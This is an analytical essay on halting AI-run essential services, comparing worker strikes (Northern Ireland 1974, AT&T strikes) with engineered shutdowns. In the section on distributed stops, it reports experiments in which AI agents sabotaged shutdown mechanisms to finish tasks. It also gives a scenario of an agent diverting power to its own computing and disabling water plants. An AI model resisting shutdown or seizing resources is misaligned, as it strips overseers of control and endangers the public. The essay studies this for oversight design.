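# Stopping AI-run essential services: strikes and walkouts compared with engineered shutdown

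## What it means to stop an AI-run service, and the two ways of doing it

Essential services are the supplies and systems that a population cannot go without for long, such as food, transport, communications and electric power. The workers who keep such a service running can halt it by stopping work, or somebody can use a stop that engineers built into it. Bus drivers can halt the buses by staying at home because the buses do not run without them, though nobody designed the service to give them that power. A passenger can halt an escalator by pressing the red button beside it, which works for anyone and needs no one else's agreement. As AI systems take over the running of services, workers' power to halt them depends on how much human work is left, and engineered shutdown depends on whether anyone has built a stop that works on AI.

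An *AI-run service*, such as a driverless taxi fleet, is one in which AI systems make the moment-to-moment decisions, while people supervise, do maintenance or are absent. *Human withdrawal* means halting a service by refusing the work it needs, as striking bus drivers do, through a strike, a walkout or mass resignation. An *engineered stop* is any means of halting that someone has built into a system or its surroundings. Examples include buttons, automatic shutdowns, revoked access and power cut-offs. A bank uses one when it blocks a stolen card. *Kill switch* is the popular name for an engineered stop that disables a whole system at once, like the main switch in a household fuse box. An *override* replaces the system's decision with a human one while the system keeps running, as when someone turns up the heating for one evening but leaves the timer on.

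*Unattended running time* is how long a service keeps working after its staff leave. A vending machine, for example, sells drinks until it is empty. A *bottleneck step* is one that every unit of the service must pass through, like the only open till in a shop. *Replacement staff* are the managers, soldiers or new hires who do the work of those who have withdrawn, such as a restaurant owner who cooks when the chef walks out. A *safe state* is a condition in which a stopped system does no further harm. A parked car with the handbrake on is in a safe state, but an aircraft in mid-flight cannot easily reach one. A *manual fallback* is the people, equipment and procedures that can deliver the service without the stopped system, perhaps at a lower level, as when a shop takes cash and writes receipts by hand because its card reader has failed.

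### Human work as a stop nobody designed

The argument that labour is a check on power has three premises.

1. Essential services need people, day by day, to keep running.
2. Those people can refuse to work, and can refuse together.
3. Whoever owns or governs the service cannot find replacement staff before the stoppage hurts.

If all three hold, the workers can halt the service, and anyone who wants it to continue has to bargain with them.

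Coal is a strong historical case. *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009) describes how, by the end of the nineteenth century, industrial regions moved their energy from pit to railway to port to city along a few narrow channels, with large numbers of organised workers at the bottlenecks. Miners also worked in pairs with little supervision, and Mitchell attributes part of their militancy to defending that independence. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners struck at about three times the average rate for major industries. After a wave of German coal strikes in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II dropped Bismarck's hard line on social policy and backed labour reforms. Not every such strike succeeded, and the workers' leverage depended on the fuel. *How coal and oil impact democracy differently* (Morris, 2017) presents Mitchell's further thesis that the shift to oil helped keep democratic demands in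 check. If that is right, a change of technology can take away workers' leverage while their legal rights stay the same.

Borretti, in the essay *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us*, applies the argument to AI. Truck drivers can strike, factory workers can sabotage machines, police can stand back from a protest and soldiers can mutiny, so even the most powerful person depends on people who can veto the political order by withdrawing from it. Borretti then tries to make the idea exact:

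Power ⟺ (Violence ∨ Work) ∧ Coordination

A group has a say in how its state is run if and only if it has either kind of material leverage and can coordinate to use it. Medieval peasants grew all the food but were poor, scattered and illiterate, so they could not act together. Soviet citizens could read and had fairly modern communications, but surveillance and censorship kept them from organising.

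On this account, having a job is different from having leverage. If every podcaster went on strike, nothing would stop. Services make up roughly 80% of France's economy, yet workers in the remaining fifth can still paralyse it. Borretti suggests that office workers free-ride on the leverage of truck drivers and dockers, but is uneasy about this suggestion because it is hard to falsify. It predicts no visible loss of democracy until machines have taken over all the material work. That unease seems justified for the overall theory, but the three premises are easier to test, one service at a time.

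Automation weakens the first premise, but not in proportion to the jobs it removes. A strike can still halt a service that has automated nine of its ten steps if people staff the tenth and every unit passes through it. Only self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without human work, would remove the premise altogether.

The third premise probably fails sooner. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect unions to lose leverage because employers will have AI alternatives available. A few managers can also cover for a small crew, and the longer a service can run unattended, the more time its owner has to find replacements. It is less clear whether the second premise weakens. Twenty people can agree on a strike more easily than twenty thousand. But Borretti expects AI to make surveillance so cheap that a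 state could assign an analyst to every person, and Kulveit and colleagues think a state with advanced AI might shut down unrest before it has any effect.

Kulveit and colleagues treat the loss of strikes as part of a larger loss of human influence. They argue that people keep economies and states roughly in line with what people want in two ways: explicitly, through means such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and implicitly, because economies and states have always needed human labour and thought. For example, officials apply the law with discretion, soldiers can refuse orders, and a government cannot too badly harm the population from which it recruits its police. They suggest that this implicit influence may matter more, and that it is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

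Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors look after ordinary people because people yield taxes and profits and affect who stays in power. A state that lived on income from AI would, like one that lives on oil, gain little from providing schools or roads for its citizens. Its incentive to look after them could therefore weaken without anyone calling a strike.

The Oxford economist Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, adds that AI companies could launch the equivalent of national strikes by denying a country access to applications it depends on. The power to withhold a service would then pass from workers to suppliers, who would use it through an engineered shutdown.

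### Voting, law and ownership

Strikes have always been one check among several. Citizens vote, courts enforce rights, and people who own land or shares have a claim on what the economy produces whether or not they work. Norway is good evidence that such checks can hold. Its state gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, but the country had a stable democracy and a competent bureaucracy before it found any. Its sovereign wealth fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 a person. Drago and Laine cite Norway themselves, though they doubt that many states could copy it. They also concede that cultures and institutions are very slow to change, and that an incentive does not determine what a society will do.

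Kulveit and colleagues reply that the checks on the state depend on one another. If citizens live on payments from the state instead of paying taxes to it, the state gains leverage over them, and voting has to restrain the state with less help from the other checks.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with every feedback loop reinforcing the decline. Jedlička expects people to mobilise early, because they act on what they believe is coming as much as on what has already happened. That is plausible, and it makes timing important, because people who wait to strike may find that the service can run without them.

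A vote or a court order stops a service only if someone can carry it out. If the service no longer has staff, stopping it requires an engineered shutdown.

### Four kinds of engineered stop

The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, treats a stop as an institution as much as a device. It requires hardware, someone with the authority to use it, and a settled view of what evidence is enough and whose knowledge counts. Perez distinguishes four kinds of stop, which can overlap in a single case.

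An escalator's emergency button is an example of a *simple* stop. The hazard is visible, anyone may press the button, and stopping is generally safe. Even a simple stop can fail if nobody uses it. In February 2026, an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, trapped a man by his clothing, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

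A process plant, such as a refinery, needs a *sequenced* stop, in which trained operators bring it down in a set order, because an abrupt halt may release the heat, pressure and reacting material it contains. American federal rules assign emergency shutdown to "qualified operators". Another worker who sees the danger may refuse work that he reasonably believes would kill or seriously injure him, but this human withdrawal by one person leaves the plant running.

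On a railway the stop is *networked*, because halting one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, the guard of a stalled train had to go back at least three-quarters of a mile and fix detonators to the rail. These small charges exploded under the next train's wheels, signalling its driver to stop. A stationary train can also be dangerous. In July 2013 an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, with too few hand brakes applied. Firefighters dealing with a fire in the locomotive shut it down, as railway instructions directed, which cut off the air supply to the brakes. The air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town, killing forty-seven people.

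The *distributed* stop applies to AI agents, systems that plan tasks and carry them out with software tools. A model produces an instruction and a separate program executes it, often on another firm's server. Perez lists six places to intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the program, the servers that run the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Intervening at any one of them is only a partial stop. If the provider stops the model, instructions already issued may still take effect. If someone shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere. Stopping the agent also does not undo messages already sent or orders already placed. The developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system.

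Unlike an escalator or a train, an AI agent may also act against an attempt to stop it. Perez cites experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs in order to finish a task. A benchmark built from realistic, benign scenarios put resistance to shutdown at roughly 16%, and Perez reads the experiments as proof that the behaviour is possible, but not that it is common. Other agents shut down for people who have no authority to stop them. One shut itself down and deleted its files for a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Perez concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter. Such controls exist because the program that carries out the model's instructions is conventional software, and its operator can revoke a password or close an account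 whatever the model produces.

### What AI runs at present

People discussing "AI in infrastructure" often don't distinguish between older automation, AI advice and AI control. Older automation follows rules that engineers fixed in advance. For example, the safety system in a chemical plant closes valves when a reading crosses a threshold. With AI advice, a system recommends an action and a person carries it out. With AI control, the system's output takes effect without a person's approval.

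Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at the Australian science agency CSIRO report in *SoK* (2026) that operators increasingly deploy general-purpose AI in energy, water, communications and transport. In their electricity example, an AI assistant helps the operators of a transmission grid sort incidents, plan maintenance and choose what to switch. A person still takes the action, but a tired operator who is short of time may accept an unsafe recommendation because it looks consistent with procedure. At that point, the assistant's advice is close to control. The reported growth in communications does not show whether AI there makes decisions or only recommends them.

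AI control is easiest to see on the roads, where driverless taxis carry passengers. California suspended the permits of one operator, Cruise, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. For food supply, the closest evidence is about logistics. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that people had handed a small number of choices in trading and logistics to algorithms, and that human decisions still guided most economic activity. That judgement is almost two years old, and adoption has grown since.

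This evidence supports a rough ordering, with AI control much further along in some road vehicles than in the power grid, but it gives no trustworthy percentage for any of the four services. A percentage would mean little unless it distinguished a grid whose operators consult an AI assistant from one that the assistant switches itself. The evidence also implies that much of the experience of stopping automated services comes from machinery that follows fixed rules and does not resist.

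### Five questions for any stop

Strikes and engineered stops can be compared by asking the same things of each.

1. **Who can start it?** A strike needs enough of the right workers to agree. An engineered stop may need only one person, but that person has to be present and have access. Perez describes an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child with no account. People with the power to stop also often do not use it: pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to go around.

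2. **How fast does it work?** A walkout bites when the unattended running time runs out, which may be minutes or weeks. A button acts at once and can still be too late, if an agent has sold off a portfolio before its owner has read the confirmations.

3. **What else does it take down?** A rail strike that halts passengers can also halt coal. Shutting the servers behind a shared model halts every service that depends on it, including those in which nothing had gone wrong.

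4. **Does it hold against resistance?** Employers bring in replacement staff and governments send soldiers. An agent that loses one tool may substitute another, or send the task through a different channel.

5. **What delivers the service afterwards?** In another of Perez's scenarios, an agent that controls energy allocation diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Capacity returns over days, and the population has no other source in the meantime. Part of this has already happened without any AI: in early September 2026 a bloom of cyanobacteria shut down most of Israel's desalination capacity.

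## Northern Ireland, May 1974: a strike that stopped most essential services

In May 1974 a strike in Northern Ireland halted or badly reduced most essential services within a fortnight and brought down the regional government. All three premises of the argument about labour held at once: the services needed people, enough of them stopped work, and the government could not replace them in time.

Most of Northern Ireland's Protestant majority wanted it to stay in the United Kingdom, while many in the Catholic minority wanted a united Ireland. In January 1974, politicians from both communities took office in a power-sharing Executive. The Sunningdale Agreement of the previous month would also give the Irish Republic some say in the region's affairs through a Council of Ireland. Loyalists, the most militant supporters of the union with Britain, opposed the agreement. A small group of them, the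 Ulster Workers' Council (UWC), wanted to bring it down and force new elections. On 14 May the Northern Ireland Assembly backed the Executive by 44 votes to 28, and the UWC called a general strike for the next morning. Melaugh, in *Ulster Workers' Council Strike*, dates the end of the strike to 28 May, its fourteenth day, when the Executive's Unionist members resigned and the Executive collapsed. Direct rule from London followed.

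### From the power stations outwards

Anderson recounts in *Fourteen May Days* (1994) that the strike began badly, with an overwhelming majority of people going to work on the first morning. Harry Murray, the shipyard shop steward who had announced the strike, later admitted that "it wasn't organised". He had only started trying to recruit oil workers in March, when he walked four miles through the Belfast docks before he met two men who would talk to him.

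The power stations were the exception. They normally supplied about 725 megawatts at that time of year. A loyalist politician told the Assembly that the workers would first cut this to about 400 megawatts. Industry used at most a third of the total, the politician said, so homes, farms and hospitals need not suffer. By lunchtime on 15 May, supply had fallen to 60% of normal, and households and factories were losing power for four hours at a time.

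By 20 May electricity output had settled at about 40% of normal, according to *May 1974 UWC Strike* (1974), a review that Department of Commerce officials wrote that July. Melaugh puts it at about a third. Outside Belfast, blackouts now lasted longer than the periods with power. On 21 May the commerce minister, Hume, told the Assembly that only two power stations were still running (*Workers' Council Strike*, 1974). Engineers had split the grid in two, with one station supplying each half, and either half could collapse at any moment. The western half depended on a single generating set with mechanical trouble.

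Hume said industry had stopped mainly because it lacked electricity. The shortage also disrupted services whose own staff were willing to work. Petrol pumps stood idle for much of the day. Farmers dumped milk that nobody had collected or processed, and fresh food did not reach the shops. By 20 May the authorities were asking people to use the telephone only in emergencies. Many water and sewage pumping stations had no standby generators, and this became critical towards the end of the strike. The Department of Commerce had up to £100,000 to spend on generators and found reliable ones in England, but could not buy them because they were difficult to transport to Northern Ireland.

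Operators can also turn a grid down only so far. Workers' Liberty's *When Protestant workers smashed power-sharing* (2014) describes the UWC demanding output so low that the system risked a fault. When the last manual workers left Ballylumford, the station near Larne that was generating most of the remaining supply, its middle-ranking technical staff felt unable to defy the call for a complete shutdown. Senior managers struggled to persuade them even to run the machinery down in a planned order to avoid damaging it. In Perez's terms this was a sequenced stop, although it started as a walkout. The Department of Commerce dates the walkout to midnight on 22 May. Melaugh writes that the UWC announced the station would close at midnight on the 27th, which fits better with the Northern Ireland Executive's *Minutes of Executive Meeting* (1974) for 28 May, when ministers heard that the stations were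 shutting down.

### Why soldiers could not take over

Britain had about 15,000 troops in Northern Ireland, according to Papers Past's *Northern Ireland facing chaos*, a newspaper report of 20 May. Under an emergency plan for the power stations, soldiers would fill the unskilled and semi-skilled jobs while the middle-ranking technical managers carried on as usual. Once the plan was being discussed publicly, those managers at Belfast and Ballylumford signed a declaration that they would stop work if troops moved in.

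That left the government without the people who directed the plant and rationed a shrinking supply while keeping the network from failing. *Brief for Secretary of State* (1977), held by the Public Record Office of Northern Ireland, puts the number of professional engineers and technicians in the electricity service in the hundreds three years later. The service's chairman and engineering director advised that even soldiers working under senior managers would not be enough. The Army could not solve the problems of distribution either, and saboteurs could easily reach the lines and substations. *Loyalist strike dismissed as last fling* (Casciani, 2005) reports from cabinet papers that the Army thought it could not run the stations without their managers, and that nobody expected to find managers elsewhere.

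The government was short of skilled people, so more troops would not obviously have helped. At a meeting on 23 May, the Northern Ireland Executive heard an estimate that the government might need 30,000 troops, twice as many as it had there. After the strike, the Army looked into training soldiers for every vital post in the power stations and the network. Its preliminary view was that this would take at least two years and might still fail.

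Phoenix reports in *Debate raged on how to handle strikers* that about 40% of the staff at Coolkeeragh, the western power station, were reporting for duty, most of them Catholics. Hume had heard that if they were allowed to work, the strikers would close Ballylumford completely, so control of that larger station gave the strikers leverage over Coolkeeragh.

The government did try replacement staff in the oil supply, where the work was simpler. At 5 a.m. on 27 May soldiers occupied two oil depots and 21 petrol stations. The depot workers arrived for the 6 a.m. shift, found the Army in control and left. Because of trouble with a standby generator, nobody could load a tanker until late afternoon. The plan had reserved petrol for essential users with official coupons, but a minister touring Belfast ordered the stations to sell £1 of petrol to anyone, and long queues formed. The Army had escorts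 for only 25 tankers, half the number civil servants had expected. Workers' Liberty reports that less oil moved in the first few hours than under the strikers' own arrangements.

The soldiers improved quickly. They delivered through the night, and by the end the Army thought that half as many escorts would probably have been enough. But in the meantime, the government's takeover of some petrol supplies had driven away much of the labour that was still keeping other services going. Workers at the Belfast gas plant stopped producing gas for consumers. The UWC withdrew its help with essential services and declared that the Army would have to supply everything, including bread and milk. A call to close Ballylumford followed.

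### Passes, petrol and animal feed

For most of the fortnight the UWC used a *graduated withdrawal*, reducing a service in steps and holding a complete stop in reserve. It announced a total stoppage for midnight on 19 May, then called it off. Withdrawing services gradually let the strikers increase the pressure without immediately causing the deaths that a hospital blackout would have brought. It also meant that somebody had to decide who got the remaining supply.

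With electricity they could hardly choose. The UWC believed that a reduced supply would be plenty for homes and farms if industry shut down, but the electricity service could not direct power to particular kinds of customer. Farms were scattered across the whole region, so supplying them meant keeping the whole distribution system live. Oil was different, because a tanker driver can deliver to one customer and pass another by. With influence over the drivers and control of the roads, the UWC could ration fuel almost customer by customer. (Mitchell's thesis that the move from coal to oil weakened workers does not fit well here, since the last stage of delivery still needed a driver.)

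The UWC published lists of essential services, issued passes and opened a telephone line for people who thought they qualified. People also went to its headquarters, a house in a Belfast suburb, to ask for fuel. The first lists were poor. They included farmers but not the makers of animal feed, and allowed petrol to doctors but not to the hospital ancillary staff they depended on. Managers and officials then explained to the strikers how the economy worked, and the supply of fuel improved. The Department of Commerce was bitter about this help, which it thought gave the UWC the standing of a government. Some members of the official emergency committee opposed the Army's oil plan on the grounds that "the UWC were doing a good job".

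Petrol distribution under the Ulster Workers' Council (UWC) favoured loyalist areas. The Irish News' *May 25 1974* (1974) reported that about 20 garages were selling petrol under UWC supervision, all in loyalist strongholds, where men in paramilitary uniform checked drivers' permits. Catholic filling stations were getting no supplies, which left Catholic doctors and nurses in difficulty.

So people bring the resulting problems to those who stop a service gradually, but they may blame someone else. The UWC held the government responsible for every shortage because it had not ordered industry to close, and Anderson writes that by the end a large proportion of Protestants blamed the Executive for the damage.

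### Fear, support and the government's hesitation

How far this was a strike is open to dispute. Anderson calls the first few days "a story of massive intimidation" and says that workers who went home because of power cuts or fear were in a lock-out. Paramilitary groups blocked roads with hijacked vehicles and sealed off the port of Larne. Rumours spread in the Belfast shipyard that cars left there would be burned. Merlyn Rees, the British minister responsible for Northern Ireland, told the Commons that extremists had shot dead a Catholic publican and his brother near Ballymena, and that pubs in the town that had stayed open against orders were wrecked the same evening (Hansard, 1974). In *The Road to Sunningdale & the Ulster Workers’ Council Strike*, Edwards quotes Paddy Devlin, a minister in the Executive, who called the stoppage a coup.

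The causes are hard to separate even at a single factory. Two accounts of the stoppage at the Sirocco engineering works differ, and both may be true. According to The Irish News, the factory closed on the first day for lack of power. Anderson writes that many of its workers left after a UWC man in sunglasses walked between the machines shaking his fist.

Fear was only part of the explanation, though. Opponents of Sunningdale had won eleven of Northern Ireland's twelve Westminster seats that February, and Rees himself conceded after the strike that the UWC had much support among Protestants. Some of that support came late. The shipyard's chief shop steward strongly opposed the strike at first but changed his mind because of the government's attitude. When the prime minister, Harold Wilson, referred to "spongers" in a broadcast on 25 May, many Protestants took it as an insult to all of them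 and wore small sponges on their lapels. Intimidation probably explains why the factories emptied in the first days better than it explains the strike's second week. The power-station managers' motives are the hardest to judge, because the Department of Commerce says only that they gave in "for various reasons".

Accounts also differ on whether the government could have won. Devlin thought the government lost thousands of supporters by failing to arrest the organisers. William Whitelaw, who had negotiated much of the settlement for the previous British government, believed that Wilson and Rees cared less about it. Wilson argued that no army in the world could have broken such a strike. Aveyard (2015), in ‘We couldn't do a Prague’, cites the historian Paul Bew, who writes of Wilson's decision not to use the Army but finds it very hard to think of a military strategy that would have worked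 without serious loss of life.

Loyalists tried the same strategy again in May 1977, but the strike failed after about eleven days. The police kept the roads open, and the power workers stayed at their posts. According to the Northern Ireland Office's *Lessons from the Strike* (1977), these workers had decided to supply electricity if the factories were running and needed it. The government kept its specialist troops well away from the power stations, because sending them in would have caused workers in every other industry to strike. Even after three years of planning, those troops could have produced only a modest amount of power, and none without the senior managers.

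Both sides of the argument therefore seem partly right. Clearing the roads on the first morning of the strike might have kept more factories open and made it harder for the power workers to keep cutting output. Once the technical managers had refused to work beside soldiers, the government had no comparable option left. Its hesitation mattered most in the first few days, when Rees was still telling Wilson not to worry.

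### Who can halt a service, and for what

On 28 May Brian Faulkner, the head of the Executive, told his colleagues that water and sewerage were at grave risk and that a total blackout would last at least several days, even if the Army restored some power. Most ministers wanted to communicate with the strikers, preferably through a mediator. Rees refused, and Faulkner resigned. According to a later official estimate, the strike cost £225 million.

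The government that fell rested on an elected Assembly, in which two-thirds of the members had at least nominally favoured power-sharing when voters chose them in 1973. The strikers could point to the more recent Westminster result, but their leverage did not depend on which mandate was better. It would have been just as great if they had won no seats. Workers who can halt a service may use that power against a democratic government as well as for one, which makes this strike an awkward case for Borretti and others who describe strikes as a check on power. *The Spectator* (1974) complained that only Protestants had got jobs in the electricity service under the old Protestant-run government, and gave this as the reason the strikers had taken control so quickly. If that is right, decades of hiring had decided which community could cut off the electricity.

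The case suggests two questions about any other service, including one run by AI: how many people have the skills it needs to keep running, and who could replace them? In Northern Ireland a few hundred people had those skills, and nobody could have replaced them for at least two years. An AI-run service might depend on even fewer people, and if software could do their work, its owner could copy it in far less time than the Army needed to train a soldier. By 1974, American telephone companies had been learning for decades how well machinery could keep service running during a walkout.

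## American telephone strikes, 1947 to 1986: what automation did to a walkout

In April 1947 a strike by about 340,000 American telephone workers cut off most of the country's long-distance calls. In August 1983 nearly twice as many walked out, and most callers hardly noticed. Both strikes were against American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), which with its local companies, the Bell System, ran nearly all the country's telephones until a court-ordered break-up took effect in 1984. By 1983 machines were connecting nearly all the calls that operators had once connected by hand. Pay, law and the unions had also changed since 1947, so the comparison is rough.

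### How a call got through

In a manual exchange, an operator had to connect every call. Each subscriber's line ended in a socket on a switchboard, and a lamp beside the socket lit up when the subscriber lifted the receiver. An operator plugged a cord into the socket, asked for the number, plugged the other end into the socket for that line and rang the bell. On a long-distance call, operators in several cities might each have to extend the connection to the next city.

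With a dial telephone, callers sent electrical pulses instead of asking an operator for a number. Dialling a 4 interrupted the current four times, which moved a switch at the exchange four steps. After the last digit, the switches had connected the two lines without an operator. AT&T converted its whole network between 1919 and 1978, starting with local calls. In the early 1940s, operators still connected about half of local calls and every long-distance call, according to Simpson's *The Washington Telephone Traffic Union and its Leader Mary Gannon*.

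### 1947: most long-distance calls stop

Nearly 340,000 workers went on strike, according to the news magazine Time. A press caption in the photograph archive Calisphere (1947) gives about the same total, with 287,000 members of the National Federation of Telephone Workers and 53,000 workers from other unions. Prairie Public's *Telephone Strike* (2009), a radio history, puts the federation's membership at 630,000, which looks far too high. According to the caption, the strike knocked out 80% of long-distance calls on its first day but less than a quarter of local service.

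During the 1947 strike, AT&T put supervisors at the switchboards. Crowther and Herlihy, of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, credited them and the dial exchanges with keeping partial service going in most areas. Reports differ on how well the supervisors coped. Prairie Public says that for weeks fewer than one long-distance call in four went through. *U.S. Phone Strikes Settled After Three Weeks' Stoppage* (Grey River Argus, 1947) reported that long-distance service was at 40% of normal after about three weeks, and that automatic telephones had worked "almost perfectly" throughout. Both figures for long-distance service could be right if the supervisors got better with practice.

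Repairs stopped too. A snowstorm had brought down lines in North Dakota and Minnesota, and maintenance workers refused to fix them. The Associated Press had to send its news to Bismarck by teletype through Helena, Montana.

A small group of workers could badly disrupt a manual network. Time reported that in an earlier dispute only 8,000 men, who installed switchboard equipment, were demanding a raise, yet long-distance service was paralysed in 44 states. Executives and clerks filling in at the switchboards "fell hopelessly behind the blinking lights". The operators had probably refused to cross the installers' picket lines, since the federation's rules required member unions to respect one another's.

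The 1947 strike stopped many calls because the telephone service still needed its workers, but they won little because they could not stay united for long enough. AT&T refused to negotiate nationally and settled with the unions one by one. In Pennsylvania, maintenance workers who had asked for $12 more a week accepted up to $4. After New York's workers also settled separately, the union federation's unity collapsed within days.

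By 1968 automation had extended to long-distance calls. Time's *Telephones* reported that a strike by 200,000 workers that year caused only minor breakdowns. The union's negotiator dialed its president in Washington directly from a New York hotel, and the president then used the same network to alert the other strike teams.

### 1983: a strike that most callers did not notice

On 7 August 1983, after contract talks failed, three unions began a 22-day strike. The Christian Science Monitor's *Telephone strike talks* (1983) put the number of workers on strike at 675,000. Machines now handled about 97% of basic telephone service. The press often repeated that figure, according to Cabins's *The Line You Have Reached... Disconnect It!* (2010), which takes the strikers' side. That September, The Christian Science Monitor's *Automation turns job security into major union battle cry* reported that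 the public was "pleasantly surprised" to find that it could still call friends and business contacts.

People who needed an operator or directory enquiries had to wait. AT&T relied on its managers, about 250,000 of them by Cabins' count, who commonly worked twelve-hour days, six days a week. In POTs and PANs' *Telecom Strikes*, one manager recalls that Southwestern Bell told him at midnight on a Saturday to report at once as an operator. He and a handful of colleagues walked into a St. Louis centre with about sixty operator positions, all flashing with waiting calls, and the first day or two was "largely a disaster". A woman rang from a phone booth because her husband was having a heart attack. The booth stood where three towns met, each with its own emergency system, and the manager did not know which one to call, though a regular operator would have known. He tried all three and took ten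 minutes to find a dispatcher who would send an ambulance.

The managers doing outdoor repairs fell behind immediately. Thunderstorms kept bringing down lines, and the backlog grew every day even as the managers got better at fixing them. Then Hurricane Alicia hit Texas and seriously damaged the network. Strikers on the coast had offered to work without pay in an emergency if the hurricane came ashore, so they were choosing not to cause the worst harm the strike could do.

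The strike also disrupted AT&T's paperwork. The company was due to break up on 1 January 1984, which required an enormous amount of clerical work, and the typists, data processors and filing clerks were on strike. Callers could not see this disruption, but Cabins considers it the company's greatest weakness and writes that the strike crippled AT&T's ability to process information.

The unions won substantial concessions even though the strikers' absence had gone largely unnoticed. AT&T dropped its demand that workers pay more towards their health insurance, and agreed to raise pay by an estimated 16.4% over three years. Workers moved into lower-grade jobs because of technology or the break-up kept their old pay for three years, and long-serving staff who left because their jobs had become obsolete got a supplementary income for four years. The agreement also included a retraining fund of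 either $31 million or $36 million, depending on the account. But the unions did not get guaranteed job security, which mattered most to workers whose jobs were being automated.

Explanations for these gains vary. APWU's *Labor History* (2025), from the American postal workers' union magazine, credits the poor state of repairs and installations. Cabins adds sabotage, with perhaps a thousand incidents nationwide, including a severed cable that cut off the army base at Fort Dix. Sabotage differs from withdrawing labour, and at Fort Dix it stopped service, which the walkout could not do. AT&T was also rich and growing, so it could afford to settle. The break-up probably best explains the timing. It gave the company a date by which it needed its clerical staff back, and Cabins reports that AT&T wanted peace while it reorganised. Strikers at another equally automated network might not have had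 such a deadline to exploit.

### A formula for the first day

The immediate effect of a strike is easy to estimate when each unit of a service, such as a telephone call, either needs a person or does not, and one unit does not hold up another. Let *h* be the share of units that need a person, and *r* the share of that work that replacement staff can cover. Then

immediate loss = h × (1 − r)

On its first day, a strike can stop at most *h*, the share of calls that need a person, however badly the replacements do. It stops no calls if none need a person, and all calls if every one does and there are no replacements.

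AT&T's next big strike, in June 1986, supplies the numbers. The company had by then given up its local networks but still carried 80% of the long-distance market. When 155,000 workers walked out, its spokesman gave The Harvard Crimson's *155,000 Strike AT&T, Slow Phone Service* the figures. AT&T handled an average of 33 million calls a day, and about 10% of them needed an operator. On the first day, a Sunday, 10,000 managers worked the switchboards in place of the usual 12,000 operators:

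0.10 × (1 − 10,000/12,000) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7% of calls.

Monday was the busiest day of the week, with 24,000 operators normally on duty. If the same 10,000 managers turned up:

0.10 × (1 − 10,000/24,000) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8%.

These are estimates from staffing levels. Nobody counted the calls that failed, and many callers heard a recording that asked them to wait. The estimates are also calculated as if managers worked as fast as operators, which was clearly untrue in St. Louis for the first day or two. If managers worked at half that speed, the losses would be 5.8% on the Sunday and 7.9% on the Monday. But about 4,000 of AT&T's 36,000 union operators belonged to another union and kept working. If they made up their usual ninth of each shift, the losses with managers at full speed would fall to about 0.6% and 4.7%. Longer shifts for the managers would reduce the losses further.

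Every long-distance call in 1947 needed an operator, so *h* was 100%. We can therefore solve the formula for a rough value of *r*, using the share of calls that got through.

| Long-distance calls | Needing an operator (*h*) | Covered by replacements (*r*) | Immediate loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947, first day | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| 1947, after three weeks | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| 1986, Sunday | 10% | 83% | 1.7% |
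| 1986, Monday | 10% | 42% | 5.8% |

On the Monday in 1986, AT&T's managers could cover about the same share of the operators' work as its supervisors had covered three weeks into the 1947 strike, but the loss of service was about a tenth as large. Almost all of that difference came from automatic dialing, with very little due to better strike-breaking.

The formula counts every call equally, but the calls that still needed an operator were often the awkward ones, and a few, like the one from the St. Louis phone booth, were desperate. Losing 2% of calls could therefore cause much more than 2% of the harm of losing them all.

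### Seven months in New York

The formula also leaves out time. An exchange can connect calls without its staff, but cables still break and new customers still want lines. If managers can do only half the daily repairs, a three-week strike leaves a backlog of ten and a half days' repairs. If the returning staff can do 10% more repairs each day than come in, they will need 105 days to catch up. These numbers are only an illustration, but when a strike at the telephone company Verizon ended in August 2000, The Cornell Daily Sun (2000) reported that clearing the backlogged orders might take anywhere from a couple of weeks to several months.

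On 14 July 1971, about 500,000 Bell System workers walked out across the country. Most returned within days, but some 38,000 at New York Telephone rejected the national settlement and stayed out for 218 days. The company had decided at the start not to settle, even if the strike was long. It could hardly have taken that risk if its exchanges had needed an operator for every call.

New York Telephone eventually gave way, for several reasons that the trial judge identified in a later lawsuit, *New York Tel. Co. v. NYS Dept. of Labor* (Owen, 1977). Businesses were pressing the company to restore normal operations and install the new equipment they had ordered. The strikers were also drawing unemployment pay, which New York allowed after eight weeks, and they had at least six months of it left. Much of the cost fell on the company, whose credit with the state's unemployment fund had dropped from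 more than $40 million to almost nothing.

So the backlog was one pressure among several, and Owen does not say how much it counted. The company was suing over the unemployment pay and had every reason to stress that instead, which makes the finding about installations more believable. (Higher courts later overturned Owen's ruling that the payments were unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Telephone Co. v. New York Department of Labor* (1979) turned on what Congress had meant to allow, so it leaves the account of the settlement intact.)

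New York is an imperfect test of the strike's effects because its telephone service already had problems. Time reported around 1969 that American service was deteriorating noticeably in many areas, and blamed New York Telephone's problems partly on its decision to hold down investment in 1968. The same report gives a clearer example from Boston, where New England Telephone said it was still suffering from a four-month strike by equipment installers the previous summer.

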